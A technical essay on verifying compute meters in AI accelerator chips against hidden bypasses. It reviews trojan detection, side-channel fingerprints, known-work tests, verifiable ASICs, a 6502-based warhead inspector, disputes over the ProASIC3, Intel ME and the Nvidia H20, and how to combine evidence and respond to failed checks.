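Tests designed to find manufacturing faults are poor at activating hardware trojans. Across eight standard circuits, they activated 75% of two-signal triggers but only 20% of four-signal ones. MERO's tests detected at least about as many trojans as random inputs did, with about 85% fewer tests, but MERO performed poorly on larger designs. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) cites a result in which it activated only 0.2% of the triggers in a small processor.

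DETERRENT uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to find large groups of rare signals that can all take their rare values at once. A solver then finds an input for each group. Gohil and colleagues planted 100 random four-signal trojans in each of several circuits, including a processor with 23,511 gates. They compared DETERRENT with several other methods, including TARMAC, which finds such groups by random sampling.

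| Method | Triggers activated, average of four small circuits | Triggers activated in the processor | Tests used on the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 28% | 0% | 25,000 |
| Commercial factory-test software | 10% | 0% | 796 |
| TARMAC | 83.5% | 100% | 25,000 |
| DETERRENT | 96% | 97% | 1,304 |

The processor has about twice as many gates as one of Petrie's proposed security blocks, so these methods can handle a circuit the size of a meter. But they require direct control of the chip's registers, which testers normally have only in factory test mode.

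The bigger difficulty is that DETERRENT and MERO both start from a netlist known to be free of trojans, but the verifier has only the netlist it approved. Tests based on that netlist might activate logic that someone added later. But if the approved netlist already contained the bypass, the verifier would do better to analyze the netlist with a solver than to guess at triggers on the finished chip.

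*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) addresses processors whose buyers have no design files. The researchers simulated an open-source processor to find events that rarely happen inside it, such as an arithmetic overflow, and had a language model write programs to cause them. They then ran the programs on a different processor with the same instruction set. The programs triggered between 79% and 100% of the rarest events, depending on the part of the processor.

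On another processor with a similar instruction set, the figure was 85%, but the new programs added only about 2% to what ordinary benchmark programs had already triggered. These figures also count rare events, not trojans caught. An accelerator with a private instruction set has no similar open-source processor for COVERT to learn from, so COVERT would be more useful for any standard processor cores on the chip than for the arithmetic array.

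### Power, timing and emissions

A trojan may affect a chip's physical behaviour without changing any output. Extra gates draw a little current even when they are dormant, and attaching them to an existing wire slows its signal slightly. Engineers use the term "side channels" for power use, timing, heat and electromagnetic emissions, because these reveal something about what happens inside the chip.

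Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) used side channels to build a fingerprint for a chip design. Engineers run a few chips from a batch and record side-channel measurements. A statistical model of those measurements allows for noise and small differences between genuine chips. The engineers then take these chips apart to confirm that they are genuine. They can compare the remaining chips with the fingerprint without damaging them.

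In power simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit, but one ten-thousandth of an H100 is still eight million transistors. A whole security block of 40,000 transistors is 200 times smaller, and a bypass might need only a few dozen transistors. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise consider side channels most effective for trojans that take up more than about 0.1% of a circuit's area. The effect of a much smaller trojan tends to be lost in the normal variation between chips.

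In *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, Huang, Bhunia and Mishra look for inputs that make a trojan more visible in side channels, even when the tests can't fully activate it. Forte, Bao and Srivastava use the temperature sensors already in many chips to look for unusual heat when a trojan activates in service. They tested this approach in simulation.

Better measurements don't help if the bypass is in the approved layout, because the chips used as the golden reference also contain it and the rest of the batch matches them.

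Some methods avoid the need for a golden reference by comparing a chip with itself. The tester repeats the same operations at different times and looks for a change in power use, which could come from a hidden circuit whose internal state has changed. This can work even if every chip contains the trojan. But a bypass that just waits for a command has no changing state to detect, and a legitimate operation counter could cause a false alarm because its state changes with use.

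Fingerprinting is more useful against a second variant of the chip, because the chips in the data centre may have measurably different fingerprints from the laboratory's samples. The verifier could screen thousands of chips this way and send the unusual ones for imaging.

### Checking the meter with known work

A bypass may be tiny and still hide a large amount of computation, so the verifier can give the chip work of a known size and check that the meter counts all of it. This test does not require a chip known to be free of bypasses for comparison, because the verifier can calculate the expected reading.

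Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions, which makes

2n³ − n² operations.

This gives 112 for 4-by-4 matrices, as before, and 127,984,000,000 for 4,000-by-4,000 matrices. The verifier gets a signed reading, runs the multiplication and gets another reading. If the specification counts multiplications and additions separately, the two readings must differ by exactly the calculated number. Differences between individual chips don't matter, because a correct counter gives the same count on all of them.

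The verifier has to write the test's instructions itself, because ready-made software may enlarge the matrices to fit the hardware or use Strassen's method, which replaces eight half-size multiplications with seven. Either would change the count even on a chip with no bypass.

The verifier must also confirm that the chip did the work, which it can do with a method named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the chip returns C as the product of matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. Each check takes about 96 million operations, roughly 1,300 times fewer than the full multiplication. A wrong answer passes a check at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 checks with fresh random lists is less than one in a million. The method works best with whole numbers, because rounding errors could make a correct answer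 fail.

One multiplication tests very little of a meter, so the verifier would vary the conditions:

| Test | Correct result | What a wrong result could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the chip idle for an hour | The count stays the same | Firmware that rewinds the counter |
| Run the same job in every number format | The count rises as the specification requires for each | A format whose arithmetic bypasses the counter |
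| Run two jobs at once | The count rises by the sum of both | Arithmetic units with no connection to the counter |
| Restart the chip halfway through a job | The earlier operations stay in the count | A reset that erases part of the count |
| Time a large job | The chip is no faster than its declared units allow | Undeclared arithmetic units, or an understated speed |

Real AI workloads would exercise the chip more fully. Baker and colleagues propose that physically secured chips rerun parts of the work a company has declared, to check that the declaration is accurate. A verifier could count the operations in the code for those parts, then use them to test a meter. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to deceive a verifier who relies on such reruns as a research problem.

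These tests should catch a badly built meter or a bypass that is always on, but they would not catch a second array that stays idle throughout testing.

### Dormant bypasses and unannounced tests

A chip with a bypass that activates only on a trigger can pass every test in the table, because the designer operates the machines and can leave the bypass off until the inspection is over. Repeating the tests would only confirm that the meter works while the bypass is off.

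Waksman and the computer scientist Simha Sethumadhavan have proposed restarting chips at intervals so that a hidden timer never runs long enough to act as a trigger. Restarting helps against a trojan that has to activate itself, but an operator who knows the trigger can send it again after each restart.

Unannounced tests on production machines make the bypass riskier to use. The verifier chooses the machines and the time, and tests them with the firmware and settings they use for real work. If the bypass is on when the test job starts, the count will be too low. To avoid this, the designer must be ready to turn the bypass off on any machine at short notice, which takes extra software or staff and may leave traces in the logs.

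The test job should look like ordinary work and arrive through the same queue. A request for a signed reading could also reveal the test, so the verifier should collect readings from every machine at regular intervals, whether or not a test is running.

The verifier can also check finished work. It picks a machine and a past period at random, asks the operator what ran, reruns part of that work and compares the number of operations with the meter's readings from that period. The operator can't go back and turn off a bypass that was active then. If the meter undercounted a job in 1% of periods, a random sample of 299 periods has a 95% chance of including at least one of those periods, by the same formula as for sampled chips.

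The operator could respond by declaring only the work that the meter counted. The declaration would then match the meter's readings, and a rerun would reproduce the declared results. The verifier would need other evidence, such as the data centre's power use and network traffic, to detect the missing work.

### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

Freivalds' method works only for matrix multiplication, but there are similar checks for many other computations. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) uses them to pair a fast untrusted ASIC (a chip made for a particular application) with a slow trusted one. The fast chip does a computation and proves that its answer is correct, and the slow chip checks the proof. Unlike most defences against trojans, this one assumes nothing about how the fast chip might misbehave, and it works even if the chip's designer was malicious.

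The protocol, which they compare to cross-examination, works roughly as follows:

1. The two chips treat the computation as layers of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.
2. The fast chip sends its answer. The slow chip uses random numbers to turn the answer into one claim about the last layer.
3. The slow chip asks more random questions, which reduce that claim to a claim about the layer before.
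4. They repeat this until they reach the inputs. The slow chip already has those, so it can check the last claim itself.

If the answer is wrong, the first claim is almost certainly false, and the fast chip has to keep giving false replies that are consistent with each other. Random questions make this very hard. In a simplified version that uses straight lines, a chip that describes the wrong line will be caught at every point except perhaps one, because two different lines cross at most once. The actual protocol uses slightly more complicated curves and chooses points from an enormous range.

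Take a computation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, and a prime of about 2^61. The chance that a wrong answer passes is less than

(14 + 5 × 20 × 14) ÷ 2^61 ≈ 6 × 10^−16.

When Wahby and colleagues wrote, producing a proof like this took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and usually more than ten million times. They hoped to offset this overhead with the gap between old and new manufacturing processes. Their trusted chip uses a 350 nm process and the untrusted one a 7 nm process, a 50-fold difference in feature size. By the usual scaling rules, this reduces a circuit's area by a factor of 2,500 (50 squared) and its energy use by a factor of 125,000 (50 cubed).

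The comparison between the pair and a single trusted 350 nm chip doing all the work used simulations and cost models rather than manufactured chips. On the number theoretic transform, a whole-number relative of the Fourier transform, the pair roughly matched the single chip at 1,024 points and was two to three times better on larger problems. On several hundred parallel calculations used in elliptic-curve cryptography, it was about twice as good. But the pair outperformed the single chip only when the fast chip's technology was more than a decade ahead of the trusted chip's, and it was still orders of magnitude less efficient than using the fast chip without any checks.

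Those figures also left out the work of supplying the slow chip with material, prepared in advance, for its random questions. Wahby and colleagues assumed that someone would deliver it on a hard drive. At 10,000 computations a second, a 10-terabyte drive would last about a day.

Several of the same researchers later called this a "preposterous assumption" and built a system that didn't need it, Giraffe, described in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017). Giraffe runs many copies of one computation on different inputs, so the copies share the preparation. It broke even on energy at about 30 copies and was about three to five times better than the single trusted chip on larger jobs. It could also handle computations about 500 times larger than the first system.

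Even so, its limit was about 100 million operations per proof, while multiplying two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices takes 128 billion. AI models also use floating-point numbers and comparisons, which are awkward to express as whole-number additions and multiplications. Proof systems have improved since 2017, but the overhead of proving everything an accelerator does would still be a serious obstacle.

A more basic limitation for a verifier is that the proof shows an answer is correct, but not that the chip did no other work. An accelerator could prove every declared result and spend the rest of its time training an undeclared model.

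This matters less in the original arrangement, because the fast chip can communicate only with the slow one, so any extra results would have almost no way out. A meter could benefit from the same isolation, but the isolation would come from controlling the chip's connections, as a trusted interposer or FlexHEG's guarantee processor would. The proof itself adds nothing to the operation count.

### A warhead inspector built on a 1970s processor

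Both sides also have to be able to trust the verifier's own equipment. Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this problem for decades. They want to confirm that a warhead is real before its owner dismantles it, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal its secret design. One proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and shows only a pass or a fail. The owner has to trust it not to leak secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that a pass is genuine.

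In the early 2000s, American officials showed visiting Russian inspectors a green light to confirm that weapon components were real. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, one of the Russians replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. The Americans owned the weapon, built the testing machine and controlled the room, much as the designer here owns the models, builds the chip and runs the data centre.

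*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors. An H100 has about 19 million times as many.

The 6502 is so small that it leaves very little room for a hidden function. It also dates from the 1970s, so its designers could not have planned a backdoor for an inspection device that didn't exist yet. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. Manufacturers may have made as many as ten billion 6502s.

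The device records 262,144 radiation events, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the number in each group, M, with the number from a reference warhead, T, by adding up

(M − T)² ÷ T

over all 12. A group with 10,300 events where the reference had 10,000 adds 9 to the total. If the total is too high, the object fails. In tests with ordinary radioactive sources, the prototype picked up subtle differences. The designs are public and cost about $250 to build.

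Like chip fingerprinting, this method needs a genuine reference. Kütt and Glaser suggest that inspectors could choose a warhead at random from a deployed weapon as the reference. The prototype also has newer parts, including a ready-made high-voltage supply, which they say a builder could replace with simple components.

A verifier could build its own instruments the same way. Comparing two meter readings, recording a power measurement or checking a file's hash takes very little computing power. An old, well-understood processor could do this, and each side could examine units picked at random from existing stock. Checking a digital signature would be slow, but the verifier could wait. The designer would also benefit, because it needs assurance that the instruments aren't copying its models.

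An old processor is still far too slow to replace an accelerator. The Apple IIe's 6502 runs at one million cycles a second and needs at least two cycles to add a pair of 8-bit numbers. Even if it did nothing but add, it would take about 125 years to perform as many operations as an H100 can in one second.

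## Judging anomalies and combining the evidence

Any thorough inspection of a large chip will turn up features that nobody can immediately explain. Some are bugs, and some are test functions that engineers built for the factory and then failed to remove or lock. A few might be deliberate bypasses. The same circuit could be any of these, so the verifier needs evidence from outside the circuit.

### Questions to ask about an unexplained feature

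In the example accelerator, the model checker found a mode in which the array runs while the counter is stopped. If this mode was on the list of test modes that the designer signed before the audit, the designer at least didn't hide it. An explanation written after the discovery is much less convincing, because the designer can fit it to whatever the verifier found. The mode is more suspicious still if the documents say that no such mode exists.

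What a hidden mode can reach matters more than who put it there, and the verifier can work that out from the netlist without asking anyone. A mode that stops the counter invalidates the four claims about the meter, while one that only reads a temperature sensor doesn't threaten them.

An innocent explanation has to account for everything the feature does. Factory testing would explain why the mode runs the array, but not why it stops the counter, since engineers can test the array with the counter running.

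The verifier should also find out who knew about the mode. If it is really for factory tests, the test firm's programs should use it, and the test engineers should be able to describe what a failed test looks like. If only two RTL engineers have heard of it, the factory-test explanation is doubtful.

Finally, the designer should be able to show the mode's history, including the request that led to it and the review that approved it. Chip companies keep source code in systems that record who changed each line, when, and usually why. The designer could forge these records, so the verifier should have it deposit a hash of the whole code history with an outside party every week from the start of the project. A history invented later wouldn't match the hashes. Missing records prove little by themselves, especially for an old design.

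### Why rules should not depend on intent

The answers may raise or lower suspicion without settling the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 designers would build in a bypass and 50 of those 100 would use a mode like this one, while 45 of the 900 honest designers would leave such a mode in by mistake. Finding the mode then raises the probability of a bypass from 10% to 50 ÷ 95, or about 53%. That is a strong reason to remove the mode, but it is a weak basis for an accusation because nearly half of the designers who left such a mode in would be honest.

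A careful adversary would disguise a bypass as human error, just as the agencies behind Crypto AG asked for weaknesses that looked like mistakes. A real mistake can also become a deliberate bypass after the chip is made. If an engineer forgets to lock a test mode, a manager who learns about it years later can use it to hide computation.

The rule should therefore forbid the feature whatever the reason for it. A verifier can check from the RTL whether any mode stops the counter while the array works, but not whether a mode was intended to evade the counter. A strict rule will sometimes catch honest designers, but they know the rule before they start, and the remedy is the same for them as for anyone else. Penalties can still depend on intent where there is evidence of it.

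The rules can also cover a designer that refuses to answer. Baker and colleagues note that a verification regime could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. It could also presume that the designer is hiding a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

ProASIC3 is a family of FPGAs, chips whose buyers set the logic by loading a configuration file. The American company Actel designed it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Actel later became part of Microsemi. A configuration can contain a valuable design, and Actel stated in its documents that nobody could read it out of the chip through the test port or by any other method.

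Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported that this was untrue. Working without design files, they tried commands on the test port, measured the chip's power use, and found a function that required a 128-bit key. They extracted the key in about a day using a measuring technique that Woods's company had patented. They estimated that ordinary power analysis would take 2,000 years. The key unlocked many undocumented functions, including one that read out the configuration.

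Skorobogatov and Woods distinguished backdoors from the undocumented commands that most manufacturers leave in their chips for debugging. A backdoor, they wrote, gives access to the user's design when that is supposed to be impossible. They argued that the backdoor they found in Actel's chip was deliberate, because files in Actel's design software referred to it and it was part of the chip's security scheme.

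Microsemi replied on 31 May 2012 that there was "no designed feature" for circumventing a user's security (Evertiq, *Microsemi refutes researcher claims*, 2012). In a longer extract in Schneier (2012), *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, Microsemi said that the researchers' key gave access to an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. It said that it had disabled this facility on all shipped chips, and that opening it on a chip a customer had programmed required the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that one key worked across four product families, and that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, which Microsemi didn't tell customers about.

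Security researcher Robert Graham suggested in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012) that both sides might be right. The researchers could have opened a level of access that customers didn't know they had to lock. But he called Microsemi's response dishonest because it ignored the main point, that the company had assured customers no readback function existed in any mode.

According to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Microsemi later confirmed that the feature was the factory test interface. This explains the feature's purpose, but not why the documents said readback was impossible. It also doesn't show whether their writers knew about the interface. The two accounts of how well a passcode protected it still conflicted.

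The dispute shows how quickly people can assign blame before the evidence supports it. An early draft became public by accident, and many reports claimed that Chinese manufacturers had put a backdoor in an American chip. The researchers said they had never claimed this and believed the feature dated from the design stage. A verifier should report what a feature does and name a culprit only if there is separate evidence of who added it.

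A meter with an interface like this would fail the strict rule if the interface had access to the count, even if the interface also had an innocent use. The designer couldn't repair existing chips with an update. Skorobogatov says that only a new chip design can remove the ProASIC3 interface, and that protective measures just make an attack slower and more expensive.

### Intel's undocumented off switch

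The Management Engine is a small separate processor in Intel's chipsets. It helps start the main processor and has access to almost all the data on the computer. Some owners considered it a security risk and wanted to turn it off, but Intel offered them no way to.

In August 2017, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found a one-bit setting with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable" in a configuration file they had unpacked from the tools Intel gives to motherboard makers. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* describes how a web search linked the name to a programme of the US National Security Agency.

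The researchers set the bit, and the engine stopped responding to commands. They traced this to the firmware, which still had the engine initialise the hardware but then made it wait in a loop instead of starting its main programs. They also removed some critical modules. With the bit set, the engine didn't crash, which indicated that it had stopped before it needed them.

Intel confirmed the link to the NSA programme in a statement to the researchers. It gave the same statement to The Register, which published it in *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017). Intel said that equipment makers had asked for the change because a customer was evaluating the programme, and that it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it. Positive Technologies found this plausible, since government agencies often want to reduce the risk of leaks. But the setting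 also changes one bit in Boot Guard, Intel's system for verifying start-up code, and the researchers couldn't find out what that bit controls.

This feature's purpose is much better established than that of most anomalies, and it protected users from a component they distrusted. It would still be unacceptable in a meter. If the Management Engine had contained an accelerator's operation counter, the same bit would have turned off the metering and left the machine working.

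The researchers also found what looks like an accidental off switch. An unofficial tool for shrinking the firmware deleted a settings file, and on some versions the engine then disabled itself. They believe that the relevant value stays at zero when the file is missing, and that zero switches the engine off. To an owner, this accident would look much the same as the deliberate setting. A meter's specification should therefore require the array to stop when settings are missing or unreadable.

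### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had developed to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for its claim that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. A bill introduced that May would have required such features, but it had not advanced.

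This evidence concerned what Nvidia could build and what some politicians wanted it to build. The reported allegations didn't identify a circuit, command or firmware version in the H20. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, went further and claimed that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor. The People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs".

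Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its fuller statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that such features would help hackers and cited the failure of the Clipper chip, but included no design files, test results or outside audit of the H20.

The statement also distinguished a kill switch wired into the chip from optional software that the customer controls. That distinction has since become less clear, because Nvidia plans to make its location-checking software compulsory for many foreign cloud companies. The requirement is not evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but a regulator might reasonably object to any tracking that customers can't refuse. If a rule forbids "backdoors" without defining them, it would be unclear whether such tracking counts.

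A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The commercial effects still came quickly. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Nvidia later stopped making the chip, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. In May 2026 it still didn't know whether it could sell the more powerful H200 in China, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026).

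Neither Nvidia nor the regulator has publicly settled whether the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia could not have proved that the chip had no backdoor of any kind, but it could have answered a narrower question, such as whether any command that arrives over a network can stop the chip. For that, the regulator would have had to specify the property to test, agree with Nvidia on which files and chips to examine, and say what result would satisfy it.

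The summons also came during a dispute between Washington and Beijing over chip exports, so both sides had reasons to take the positions they did. Because a verifier can have its own motives, fixing the criteria before the inspection also protects the designer.

### What each method can find

In the table below, "yes" means a method is designed to find that kind of bypass, though it may still miss one. "Partly" means it can find only some forms of it, or only under favourable conditions.

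| Method | Gap in the specification | Extra route or test mode in the approved design | Change after approval | Second variant of the chip | Dishonest firmware | Copied key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification review | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Audit of the design files | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Formal proof | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Equivalence checking | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
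| Mask custody and foundry logs | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Imaging of sampled chips | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Side-channel fingerprints | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Unannounced tests with known work | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Firmware review and attestation | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Witnessed key generation | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

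The methods also need different access, and each leaves something open even when it finds nothing.

| Method | Access needed | What a clean result cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Specification review | The draft, and the right to change it | A design that departs from the specification |
| Audit of the design files | All RTL, build scripts and netlists | Hidden logic that resembles ordinary code |
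| Formal proof | The RTL and every assumption | A missing property or a false assumption |
| Equivalence checking | The approved RTL and the final netlist | A bypass already in the RTL; analogue effects |
| Mask custody and foundry logs | The mask maker and the foundry | Undeclared production elsewhere |
| Imaging of sampled chips | Random chips, the approved layout and a laboratory | A bypass in the approved layout; altered chips outside the sample |
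| Side-channel fingerprints | Many working chips, and a few to take apart | Very small changes; a bypass in every chip |
| Unannounced tests with known work | Production machines and their job queue | A bypass that is off during the test |
| Firmware review and attestation | Source code for every signed version; a sound root of trust | False attestations made with a copied key |
| Witnessed key generation | The room and equipment where the keys are made | Later theft of a key |

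Only one method addresses copied keys, so a verifier that skips it can't compensate with a better audit. Several methods address a bypass in the approved design, but the two most important start from the same RTL and depend on the same specification.

### How clean results add up

Let p be the probability of a bypass before any checks, and m the probability that a bypass would escape all of them. Assume that an honest chip always ends up with a clean result, because the verifier investigates and clears any false alarms. If every check is clean, the probability of a bypass becomes

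pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p).

All the numbers in this example are invented. The starting probability of a bypass is 10%, and three independent checks would catch one 60%, 70% and 50% of the time.

| Clean results so far | Chance that a bypass would have escaped | Probability of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| First check (catches 60%) | 40% | 4.3% |
| Second check (catches 70%) | 12% | 1.3% |
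| Third check (catches 50%) | 6% | 0.7% |

The final figure depends heavily on how independent the checks are. If all three share the same blind spots, the weaker two find nothing that the best one would miss, so a bypass escapes 30% of the time and the probability that there is one falls only to about 3%. Three programs that search the same RTL for rarely used circuits might come close to this, whereas imaging a chip and watching the keys being made have much less in common.

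The verifier may also overestimate the catch rates, since the designer can adapt to known tools. If each check catches half as many bypasses as the verifier thinks, three clean results leave about a 3.7% probability of a bypass, even if the checks are fully independent.

Some bypasses may be undetectable by any of the checks. Suppose one of the original ten percentage points represents a copied key, which none of the three checks can detect. The final probability is then about 1.7%, and no number of further checks with the same limitation could bring it below 1.1%. Witnessing the key generation would therefore be more useful than a fourth audit of the RTL.

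The starting probability is the hardest number to defend, because nobody knows how often designers in this position cheat. Clean results from the three independent checks divide the odds of a bypass by about 17, whatever the starting odds, so someone who starts at 50% ends at about 5.7%. The verifier could therefore publish its estimate of m, with reasons, and let others apply their own starting probability.

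Evidence from outside the chip can help because it fails for different reasons than inspection of the chip does. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches as largely independent, including network taps, power sensors and staff interviews. These three may reveal that a company is using a bypass even if nobody has found the circuit.

### When a check fails or remains inconclusive

The verifier should respond to an alarm according to what it still needs to know. If the alarm has several possible explanations, the verifier can ask for the access that would distinguish them, such as the code history of one block, the test firm's programs or more sample chips. It should set a deadline and say in advance what it will conclude if the designer refuses. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, including physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical checks that aren't ready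 yet.

If the verifier confirms a forbidden feature, the designer should redesign the block to remove the feature, not just lock it. Chips already in service will still have the feature, so the verifier needs an interim arrangement for them.

It can keep those chips in use but rely less on their reports. The most cautious approach is to assume that each chip ran at full speed the whole time. At the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 1,000 chips running for 30 days would count as about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, regardless of their meter readings. The designer would then have a strong incentive to repair the meter.

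Outside measurements could reduce this estimate. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but the operators were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work, and no published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

Another option is to limit what the chips can do with unmetered computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group but very slow links to everything else. A group could still run a model and send out text, but it couldn't efficiently share the much larger volume of data needed for a big distributed training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. It wouldn't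 require access to the company's code.

Withdrawing approval is appropriate when the designer refuses necessary access, has used a bypass, or can't offer a safe interim arrangement. But it could put thousands of expensive chips out of use, so a mistaken or politically motivated decision would do a lot of damage. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

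Even full approval doesn't require tampering to be impossible. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, rather than to provide absolute protection.

### New chips and new firmware

Approval should apply to a list of hashes and manufacturing records, not to a product name. When an item on the list changes, the verifier repeats every check whose result the change could affect.

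| Change | What the verifier repeats |
|---|---|
| New firmware release | Review of the changed code and everything it can write to; affected proofs; reference hash; tests with known work |
| New batch from the same masks | Mask and wafer logs; random sampling; witnessed key generation |
| Repair to a few wiring layers | Route maps and proofs on the new netlist; equivalence and layout checks; imaging of the changed layers |
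| New RTL outside the meter | Route maps and proofs, then every later step |
| New RTL in the meter, or a new operating mode | Everything, starting with the specification |
| Same RTL at a new foundry or on a new process | Everything from the netlist onwards, with new fingerprints |

A component can change substantially while keeping the same name. According to Positive Technologies, the redesign that came with Intel's 100 Series chipsets gave the Management Engine a different type of processor and a different operating system. An audit of the earlier version would have provided very little evidence about the new one.

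Shared circuits have the opposite effect, because a fault in one product may be present in others. Skorobogatov and Woods found the ProASIC3 feature in all the other Actel products they analysed, including three more families. A verifier that finds a forbidden feature should therefore reopen its approval of every chip that contains the same block. It should also reopen approvals that relied on a tool if someone later discovers a flaw in that tool, even if the chips haven't changed.

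Much of the repeated work takes little effort. Software can rerun the old proofs on new RTL overnight, and engineers can compare the two versions to see which lines to read. Imaging and key generation don't get easier in the same way, because they involve physical objects.

Firmware causes the most trouble because the designer may need to release a security fix within hours. Even a build meant for internal testing can undo a restriction, as the RTX 3060 driver did, so the verifier can't approve urgent releases without review. The verifier could let the designer install the fix at once but treat the affected chips as unmetered, and assume they are running at full speed, until it finishes the review.
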